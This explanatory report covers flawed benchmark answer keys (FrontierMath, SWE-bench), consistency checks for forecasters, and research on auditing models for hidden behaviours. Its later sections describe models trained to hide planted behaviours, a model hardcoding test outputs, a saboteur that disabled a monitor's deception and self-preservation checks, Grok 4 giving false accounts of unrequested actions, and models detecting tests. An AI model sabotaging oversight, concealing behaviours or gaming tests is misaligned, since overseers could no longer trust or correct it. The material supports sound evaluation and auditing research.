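Tests of mathematics and programming, unlike counts of goblins, need reference answers, and some of those answers are wrong. When a model answers correctly but the reference answer is wrong, the test marks the model wrong. If the question was meant to be hard, nobody has much reason to investigate. A wrong reference answer can also hide a failure by causing the test to mark a bad answer as right.

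In 2026, audits found faults in a large share of the questions in three well-known benchmarks, which are test sets developers use to compare models. Experts had already reviewed two of them.

### Errors in FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. A program can check each answer against the key, and the answers are things like very large whole numbers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

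Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate hardly changed over the following year. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave an error rate of 7% at release, listed known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

More errors came to light as models improved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two faulty problems that staff found while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest part of the benchmark. One had an error in its grading program, and five OpenAI models or settings had not received credit they deserved. The other had an error in the problem statement. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, from January 2026, also reports a misstated public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

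In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them, and Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

The 2024 reviewers found errors in only 5% of their sample. If 42% of that sample was already faulty, they caught about 12% of the errors. This estimate is rough because the benchmark grew after 2024 and the two reviews may not have counted the same things as errors. But even if the true rate were two or three times as high, mathematicians who were looking for errors would have missed most of them.

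### How the correction changed the scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose, while their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems.

It is harder to say how much a given model gained. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. This is barely possible. Excluding the two public problems, the old set had 48 problems, so 35% means GPT-5.5 solved 17. The new set has 41, of which Epoch AI had corrected at most 12. If GPT-5.5 had failed every problem that was later corrected or removed, and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. It probably didn't do quite that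 well, so some of the rise likely came from chance or differences between the test runs.

The correction also changes how to read older results. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled its 127 test runs of various models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. Staff also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. They estimated that about 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time, after allowing for errors in 10%.

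Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so only 57% had been sound from the start. Models had also solved 57% of the problems, but the match is partly coincidence, because a model can sometimes guess the intended question when a problem is misstated. Still, many of the unsolved problems were probably unsolvable as written, and 100 more attempts at such a problem will fail however good the model is. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers before the correction. If models got no credit on any of the faulty problems, the highest possible score was 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro was already close to it.

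### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

A programming task can have many correct solutions, so graders run prepared tests instead of comparing a solution with a reference answer. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix. Its solution counts as correct only if it passes every test, including those the project's developers added with their own fix.

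Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or unclear. To make SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three per task, and kept 500.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

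In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One report was a request for a diagram tool called pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the report. A correct solution that used any other name would fail before the first test ran.

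In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three reports, but the task described only the last one. Models often made the requested change correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

OpenAI found faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks it audited. It chose those tasks because o3 often failed them, and an unfair test is one reason why a model fails, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached.

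GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software. The tests for that task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added it around version 4.1. A model can therefore pass an unfair test because it saw the solution in training.

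OpenAI did not publish corrected scores. It stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for signs that models had seen the solutions and found fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. That check doesn't show whether the tests are fair. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark.

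An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents based on Codex ran the tests and searched each project's code for anything that would resolve an apparent ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731 tasks. Separately, five engineers judged each flagged task before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

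The estimate could be too low or too high. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in depth, so the count omits any faults that the filter missed. It may also include some sound tasks, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks. Mixing in some sound ones, as with planted errors, would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken.

Some of the faults made scores too high. The engineers most often complained of tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. They found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. An agent that investigates why models fail a task has less reason to question a test that the models pass.

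Models passed some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

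Reviewers can easily miss an overly strict test, because a test written for a particular fix looks reasonable beside that fix. The fault shows up when someone solves the task correctly in another way and fails the test. The failed attempts of strong models include many such solutions, which helps explain why the 2026 audits found faults that three engineers per task had missed in 2024.

### Sending disagreements back to experts

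Developers can use the same idea to check any answer key. They give the questions to one or more strong models and collect every question where a model's answer differs from the key. Experts then examine both answers, ideally without knowing which one came from the key. If the key is wrong, the developers correct it and score all the models again.

This saves little work when the model is weak. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong for 100, and the model gives the same wrong answer as the key on four of those 100. The table compares a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly with one that answers 30% correctly.

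| | Strong model (90%) | Weak model (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the key is right | 90 | 630 |
| Disagreements where the key is wrong | 96 | 96 |
| Questions for the experts | 186 | 726 |
| Share of these with a wrong key | 52% | 13% |
| Wrong keys that nobody examines | 4 | 4 |

With the weak model, experts would have to check almost three quarters of the test. When FrontierMath appeared, no model solved more than 2% of it, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. By 2026, such a disagreement was a good reason to recheck the problem.

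When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, there is more reason to suspect the key. Three models working independently are unlikely to arrive at the same twelve-digit number by luck, but they may have made the same mistake. One FrontierMath author, quoted anonymously in Epoch AI's account of the GPT-5.2 Pro test, thinks that models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had found in his own research that the truth was more subtle. An expert who reviewed this disagreement would uphold the key.

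Suppose the author had made the same assumption. The key would contain the models' wrong answer, every model would be marked correct, and nobody would send the problem to an expert. The four wrong keys that remain in the table are cases like this. Adding more models helps only if at least one of them avoids the shared mistake, and models are more alike than one might hope. In Epoch AI's pooled results, 140 of the 165 solved problems had been solved in at least two of six groups of runs, and most of the groups came from different models. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. These similar strengths are a reason to expect similar mistakes, though they don't prove it.

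Wrong answer keys are harder to notice when models have memorised them. A model that saw a wrong key in training may repeat it, just as GPT-5.2 passed an unfair programming test because it had memorised the original change. This makes the faulty question look easy and the model's high score look deserved.

The procedure finds errors that lower a model's score but misses those that raise it, so its corrections almost always increase scores. The general rise on the corrected FrontierMath is therefore good evidence that the old version scored models too low, but it can't show that the new version has no errors in the models' favour. To look for those, experts would have to solve some of the questions on which the models and the key agree, without seeing either answer.

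### Questions without a key

Some questions have no answer key, but in mathematics a computer can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Epoch AI has collected 68 unsolved problems written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. If a model submits a proof in Lean, a program checks every step.

The remaining risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean, in which case a valid proof could leave the original problem unsolved. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had a model translate the other 18. Epoch AI acknowledges that errors may remain, but checking a short statement is still much easier than checking a long proof.

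The proof assistant Lean can't check a forecast of next year's inflation or a judge's decision on bail. A developer can still use a consistency check there, which tests whether a model's answers to related questions contradict each other. If they do, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They were thinking of models that outperform the people who would have to grade them, and they tested it on three tasks:

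- **Chess.** A chess position keeps its value if one changes the board in a way that makes no difference to play, for example by swapping the two colours and turning the board round. A chess engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations of two such equivalent positions.
- **Forecasting.** A sports record can stand or improve, but it can't get worse. GPT-4 nevertheless predicted records that moved back and forth over the years.
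- **Legal decisions.** A longer criminal record should not help a defendant. One AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the record.

The chess check rests on the rules of the game and the sports check on the definition of a record, so a contradiction in either proves a mistake. The bail check rests on a principle that most lawyers would accept but that could have exceptions, so an expert should review any contradiction before calling it an error. Weng and colleagues did a similar check when they compared GPT-4o's verdicts across speakers' ages and genders.

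### A forecast that contradicts itself

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60%. In a separate conversation, someone asks for the probability that the event will not happen, and the model answers 50%. The event either happens or doesn't, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%.

Let *p* be the true probability of the event. The first forecast is off by |0.6 − *p*|. The true probability that the event will not happen is 1 − *p*, so the second is off by |0.5 − (1 − *p*)|, which equals |*p* − 0.5|. The total error is

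|0.6 − *p*| + |*p* − 0.5| ≥ 0.1.

The sum is the distance from *p* to 0.6 plus the distance from *p* to 0.5. It is exactly 0.1 if *p* lies between the two numbers, and more otherwise. So whatever the true probability is, the forecasts are off by at least 10 percentage points in total, and at least one is off by 5 or more. We can work this out before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

The contradiction would also lose the model money if it bet on its forecasts. Suppose it is willing to buy two betting slips, one for each prediction, at prices that match the forecasts: 60 and 50 cents. Each slip pays a dollar if its prediction comes true. Someone who sells the model both slips receives $1.10 and pays out exactly one dollar, because exactly one of the slips wins, so the seller is certain to make 10 cents.

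Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured how inconsistent a set of forecasts was by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. This gives one scale for many kinds of contradiction, such as rating an event more likely to happen by June than by December. Their system automatically writes related questions, collects the model's forecasts and calculates their inconsistency immediately.

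They then compared these results with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 60% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and a lower score is better. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. A developer can therefore get an indication of which forecaster is more accurate months or years before the outcomes are known. The researchers also released a set of questions that will be settled by 2028, so this indication can later be checked against the outcomes.

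### Why passing proves little

A correlation across forecasters doesn't show that any particular forecast is accurate. Suppose the true probability in the example is 55%. The model that answered 60% and 50% was off by a total of 10 points (5 + 5). A second model that answers 90% and 10% passes the check because its answers add up to 100%, but it is off by a total of 70 points (35 + 35).

A model can even pass a consistency check without knowing anything about the subject. If it answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100%. Asking for each candidate's chance of winning a three-way election would expose this strategy, because the answers would add up to 150%. More checks rule out more of these strategies, but they can't rule out a false belief that the model applies consistently. A model that wrongly believes a candidate has withdrawn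 will give that candidate no chance of winning, divide the probability sensibly among the others, and pass every check.

The two questions in a pair should be asked in separate conversations, in varied wording, because a model that sees both in one conversation can pass by subtracting its first answer from 100. Even then, the model's answer to the same question may vary slightly between attempts, so a gap of one or two points may be noise. Asking each question several times and comparing the averages separates this noise from a lasting contradiction.

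Developers should also be careful about using consistency as a reward signal. Paleka and colleagues found the correlation in existing forecasters, and training for consistency could break it. A model that learned to answer 50% to every yes-or-no question would get a perfect score on the negation check but be useless as a forecaster.

Consistency checks, like disagreements with an answer key, work best as a way to choose cases for experts to review. A large contradiction shows that something is wrong and gives the expert two specific answers to compare. When there is no contradiction, the developer still needs outside evidence, such as the event's eventual outcome or an expert's independent answer.

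## Automated searches for hidden behaviours

A consistency check can only find contradictions in answers to questions that somebody thought to ask. Developers also need to find habits that nobody suspects, such as a tendency to praise one group of users more than others. A habit is a hidden behaviour if the model shows it in some situations but doesn't report it when asked. Some developers now search for hidden behaviours with investigator agents, which are language models that question and test another model.

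Researchers test how well a search works by planting a hidden behaviour in a model. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three succeeded. People who have learned the answer cannot repeat the search on the same model, so Anthropic later gave the job to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

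### Fifty-six models with a planted behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They gave copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

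The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model had behaved that way, and then had them play that fictional model. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of concealment. In tests with 50 scenarios per model, every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

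### One investigation, step by step

The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions said that the model under test had a planted behaviour and that refusals, garbled text and ordinary lack of ability did not count.

In a successful investigation of the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the agent first chats with the model, whose answers look normal because no user in these conversations claims to work at Anthropic. The agent then uses a tool that makes the model write the user's messages. Some of the invented users introduce themselves as Anthropic researchers, so the agent suspects that this affiliation matters. It asks for feedback once as an Anthropic researcher and once as a researcher from another laboratory. Only the supposed Anthropic researcher gets unqualified praise.

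Throughout the investigation, the agent keeps a research log and a file on each suspected behaviour, including similar prompts that did not trigger it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to cut its list to at most ten guesses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these with a description of the planted behaviour. The investigation succeeds if at least one guess matches the description, and Sonnet has instructions to reject vague guesses.

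The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so the overall success rate for each set is based on 896 investigations.

### Three families of tools

**Conversation and sampling** tools use only the model's input and output text. The agent can always hold conversations with the model and add to the system prompt. In some set-ups, it can also choose the first words of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's messages or continue a plain piece of text. One set-up instead supplies finished conversations from Petri, a separate auditing tool.

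**Helper models** save the agent from writing every prompt. The agent can give a hint about what to explore, and a helper model then writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for one of the sampling methods. The agent receives all the prompts with the responses.

**Inspection tools** read or change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into features with readable labels, such as "AI governance". An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The logit lens turns activations from partway through the computation into predicted words. Steering changes the activations as the model writes, for example to make it more honest.

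| Tools in addition to conversation | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Sampling, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Helper model, continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Helper model, writing user messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model, choosing the first words of answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Conversation alone reliably revealed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these appear in ordinary answers. A search like this would therefore have had a good chance of detecting the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

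The sampling methods helped only when a helper model wrote the prompts, and most of that gain came from the models that had learned from documents. On those models, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of investigations with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups that had learned from conversations ((4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2).

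A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when continuing text. A habit that arises by accident usually isn't learned from such documents, so the 31% is probably a better guide for developers than the 58%. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, or about five of 224 investigations.

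The effect of inspection tools also depended on the models' training. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, five of the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points, whichever way the researchers had planted the behaviour.

### What Petri found and missed

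Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a program in which an auditor model acts out scenarios with the model under test. Each scenario starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to try. The auditor can set the system prompt, send messages, invent tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation. A judge model then scores the conversation.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default instructions three times on each model, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The investigator agent could read summaries of the 50 conversations that the judge had rated most concerning or bizarre, and open any of them in full.

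With this material, the agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without the material. A model may correct a mistake at first and give in only when the user insists, so a long conversation is more likely to expose deference than a single question.

For the animal welfare behaviour, the number fell from 60 to 37 of 64. That model withholds information when a user might harm animals, so a direct question, for example about pest control, can reveal the behaviour. Petri's default instructions, however, mostly create opportunities for sabotage. Agents that had read the summaries also questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which left fewer for everyday subjects like animals.

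Sheshadri and colleagues note in their summary of the study that the default instructions do not closely match the planted behaviours. The 30.9% is therefore not a general measure of Petri. A developer who worries about everyday advice should write instructions about it.

### When useful evidence did not help

Some tools produced good evidence but did not lead the agent to the answer, often because the agent did not use them. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could make the model continue plain text, it never tried. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. A helper model that produces many different prompts at once removes much of this problem.

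Other tools gave the agent too many false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its limited time investigating these false reports. On the document-trained models with weaker concealment training, the steering tool reduced success by 11 points.

The agent also misread or did not follow up some useful clues. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

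A developer who tests a tool only by checking whether its output contains a clue will overestimate how much the tool helps the agent. Someone who already knows about the cheating will see at once why the programming features matter, but the agent has to pick that explanation from among many.

### Repeating the search

A single investigation that uses only conversation succeeds 35.5% of the time. If ten such investigations were independent, all ten would fail with probability 0.645¹⁰, or about 1.2%, so at least one would succeed 98.8% of the time.

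This calculation is wrong because the models are not equally hard to investigate. The agent nearly always solves some and hardly ever solves others, and the 35.5% is an average over all of them. The table applies the same calculation to individual results from investigations that used conversation alone.

| Target | Successful investigations | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
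| Average of all 56 models | 35.5% | 98.8% |
| Animal welfare, four models | 60 of 64 | over 99.9% |
| Deference to users, four models | 17 of 64 | 95.4% |
| Opposition to AI regulation, one model | 1 of 16 | 47.6% |

The 95.4% for deference is also too high if the four models differ. Suppose that 16 of the 17 successes came from one model, one came from another, and the other two had none. Ten more investigations of each model would then almost certainly succeed at least once on the first, with about a 48% chance on the second and little chance on the others. The average over the four would be about 37%.

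Investigations of the same model tend to fail together because the agent asks similar questions each time. For example, if a model shows a hidden behaviour only to someone who says they work at Anthropic, an agent that never says this will miss the behaviour in every conversation. In the extreme case, the agent would always solve 35.5% of the models and never solve the rest, so ten investigations of each model would solve no more models than one.

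Changing the tool can help far more than repeating the search. At a success rate of 1 in 16, the agent would need 47 investigations for a 95% chance of discovering the opposition to AI regulation. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14 of 16 investigations, so two would give a 98% chance. This result may slightly overstate how well the oracle works, because the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools. A developer doesn't know in advance which tool will suit an unknown behaviour, so it makes sense to divide ten investigations among several tools.

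An agent can also improve results by combining partial findings from several investigations. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, an agent found the root cause of one model's misbehaviour 10% to 13% of the time. Combining findings in this way raised the rate to 42%.

### Ten guesses and no clean models

The success rates allow the agent ten guesses per investigation. If it always made ten different guesses and at most one could be right, 100 investigations using conversation alone would produce 1,000 guesses, and about 36 would be correct. Some of the other guesses might describe real habits of the original Llama, which the researchers did not remove, but the scoring counts only the planted behaviour.

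A developer could probably check a list of ten guesses. For example, to test whether a model favours Anthropic researchers, someone can submit the same 50 drafts with and without a line about the writer's employer and compare the feedback. But ten investigations could produce up to 100 guesses, and in a real audit, auditors have no description of the model's true behaviour to check them against.

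*AuditBench* does not report investigations of models without a planted behaviour, so it gives no false alarm rate for whole models. This gap is more serious because the agent's instructions state emphatically that there is something to find. An agent with the same instructions might list convincing suspicions about an ordinary model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include such models. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it from an audit. When one had to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing, it got the service running again by disabling the service's checks for deception and self-preservation. The researchers added two harmless versions for comparison, then ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri with about 700 instructions, producing about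 2,100 conversations.

Bowman had two hours to examine the results without being told which models were which. He identified all five correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model. The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, but it was not visible in the averages or the overall report. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,080 conversations score 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour and 20 score 10. The average is 2.08, barely above a harmless model's 2.00, but anyone who reads the highest-scoring conversations will find the sabotage immediately. Bowman used much the same method, though he also had to rule out false leads. One harmless model had written a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor, but he found no other clear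 sabotage by that model.

This is encouraging evidence that a person and an agent working together can expose open sabotage. But it includes only two harmless models and one auditor, too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that deliberately do slightly worse work to be much harder to catch, since each poor result could be an honest mistake.

### Planted and accidental behaviours

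Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model narrowly on one behaviour, which can leave clear traces in the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, likewise reports that the changes to a fine-tuned model's weights are highly concentrated. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave more scattered traces. The training data can also reveal a planted behaviour, as when the model invented Anthropic researchers because it had learned from conversations with them.

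On the other hand, accidental behaviours can be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to deny them. For example, OpenAI never trained ChatGPT to conceal its habit of mentioning goblins. A model may still fail to report such a habit if it has no information about it, and a rare habit may not appear during a short investigation.

Some of the *AuditBench* models had an unintended fault. After finishing an answer, they invented the user's reply. The researchers had a language model search 11,060 records of investigations for unplanned behaviour, and a more specific check found invented replies in 2,240 of them, about a fifth. All but five of these came from models with the stronger concealment training. On average, 11.2% of those models' training examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been.

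In the worst model, invented replies appeared in 66.3% of responses on a test designed to provoke the fault. The investigator agent had encountered this fault many times, but its task was to find the planted behaviour and ignore formatting faults. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. After retraining, the rate fell to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

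This case shows that a search with a narrower aim can miss a frequent fault, even when the evidence is already in the records. One case can't show whether accidental behaviours are generally easier to find. After the main investigation ends, investigators could search the records again for anything unusual, which takes little extra work.

### Audits of released models

Nobody knows how many hidden behaviours a released model has, so auditors can report what they find but cannot calculate a detection rate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions on each model, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three models from different companies judged each of the 362 conversations.

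Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results and rarely deceived users or cooperated with misuse. Grok 4, from xAI, deceived users more often than the others. It repeatedly took actions that nobody had asked for and then gave false accounts of them. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the average depends on how many of the instructions create an opportunity to misbehave.

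In July 2026, Anthropic also published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI systems and coached whistleblowers. These cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, but they give developers specific situations to test.

A model may behave better if it notices that it is in a test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote unrealistic instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models recognised the test fell by a median of 47.3%. The researchers developed the changes from cases where a model stated its suspicion, so they could not tell how much unspoken suspicion remained. In May 2026, when it handed Petri over to the non-profit Meridian Labs, Anthropic described an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and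 surrounding software.

Greater realism caused some models to miss opportunities to misbehave in Petri 2.0, because these appeared later and among more ordinary material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that used a version of Petri with 16 scenarios and 20 runs. Each scenario gave the model a task and an unnecessary opportunity to weaken a control over itself. Several comparison models scored zero in a scenario about copying themselves elsewhere before a shutdown, but only because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

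A model that never takes an opportunity to misbehave during testing may not have noticed it, so the result alone is not evidence that the model would resist the temptation. If a model took the opportunity in none of 20 runs but noticed it in only four, the developer has seen it refrain only four times. Auditors should therefore record both whether the model noticed the opportunity and whether it took it.

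## Estimating how many failures remain unfound

Four clean runs are weak evidence that a model behaves well, because one that misbehaved half the time would still have a 6% chance of producing four clean runs in a row (0.5⁴). Developers can use similar arithmetic to estimate how many failures no reviewer has found, but the estimates depend on which cases the reviewers saw and which failures they can recognise.

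### Correcting a reported error rate

Reviewers miss some wrong outputs and object to some correct ones. If π is the true error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of outputs that reviewers flag is

*p* = *d*π + *f*(1 − π).

Solving for the true error rate gives

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for LLM judges in this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

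The experts in the EduPanel study caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct scores. If reviewers with these rates flag 150 of 1,000 outputs, the estimated true error rate is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10), or about 14.7%.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 65 | 85 | 150 |
| Accepted | 82 | 768 | 850 |
| Total | 147 | 853 | 1,000 |

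The reported rate of 15% is close to the true rate only because the 82 missed errors and the 85 false alarms nearly cancel out. The reviewers approved more than half of the wrong outputs, and more than half of the outputs they flagged were correct.

At other error rates, the two kinds of mistake don't cancel. The same reviewers would flag 11.7% of outputs if the true rate were 5%, and 23.6% if it were 40%, so an eightfold increase in errors would look like a doubling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern is general, with uncorrected scores making inaccurate models look better than they are and accurate models look worse.

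The correction has a cost, which is that it magnifies chance variation. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + π²*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ + (1 − π)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₂] / (*d* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of outputs reviewed, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs on which the developer measured the reviewers' rates. With 1,000 outputs in the review and 100 of each kind in the measurement, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 31%.

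Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which matters more than the detection rate here because most outputs are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten wrong and ten correct outputs, to decide how to split the rest. In this example, the best split of 200 outputs would be about 44 wrong and 156 correct, but it would only reduce the margin to 15 points.

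The developer would get a much better estimate by having experts judge 200 random outputs directly. If the experts made no mistakes, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The correction is worth using when the reviewer is fairly accurate and can judge far more outputs than experts can, as is true of some LLM judges.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones (3%). The difference between the two rates is 0.84, compared with 0.34 for the EduPanel experts, so the correction magnifies errors much less.

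Even so, the correction to 65,704 verdicts depends on a false alarm rate estimated from only three false alarms. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.2% with a false alarm rate of 3%, but zero with a rate of 5%. The reported confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty.

The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers catch real errors as often as they caught the errors in the measurement. If the planted errors were too easy to spot and the reviewers above catch only 30% of real errors, the true error rate is 25%, not 14.7%. The errors in the measurement must be as hard to recognise as those in real use, but the share of outputs that are wrong can differ.

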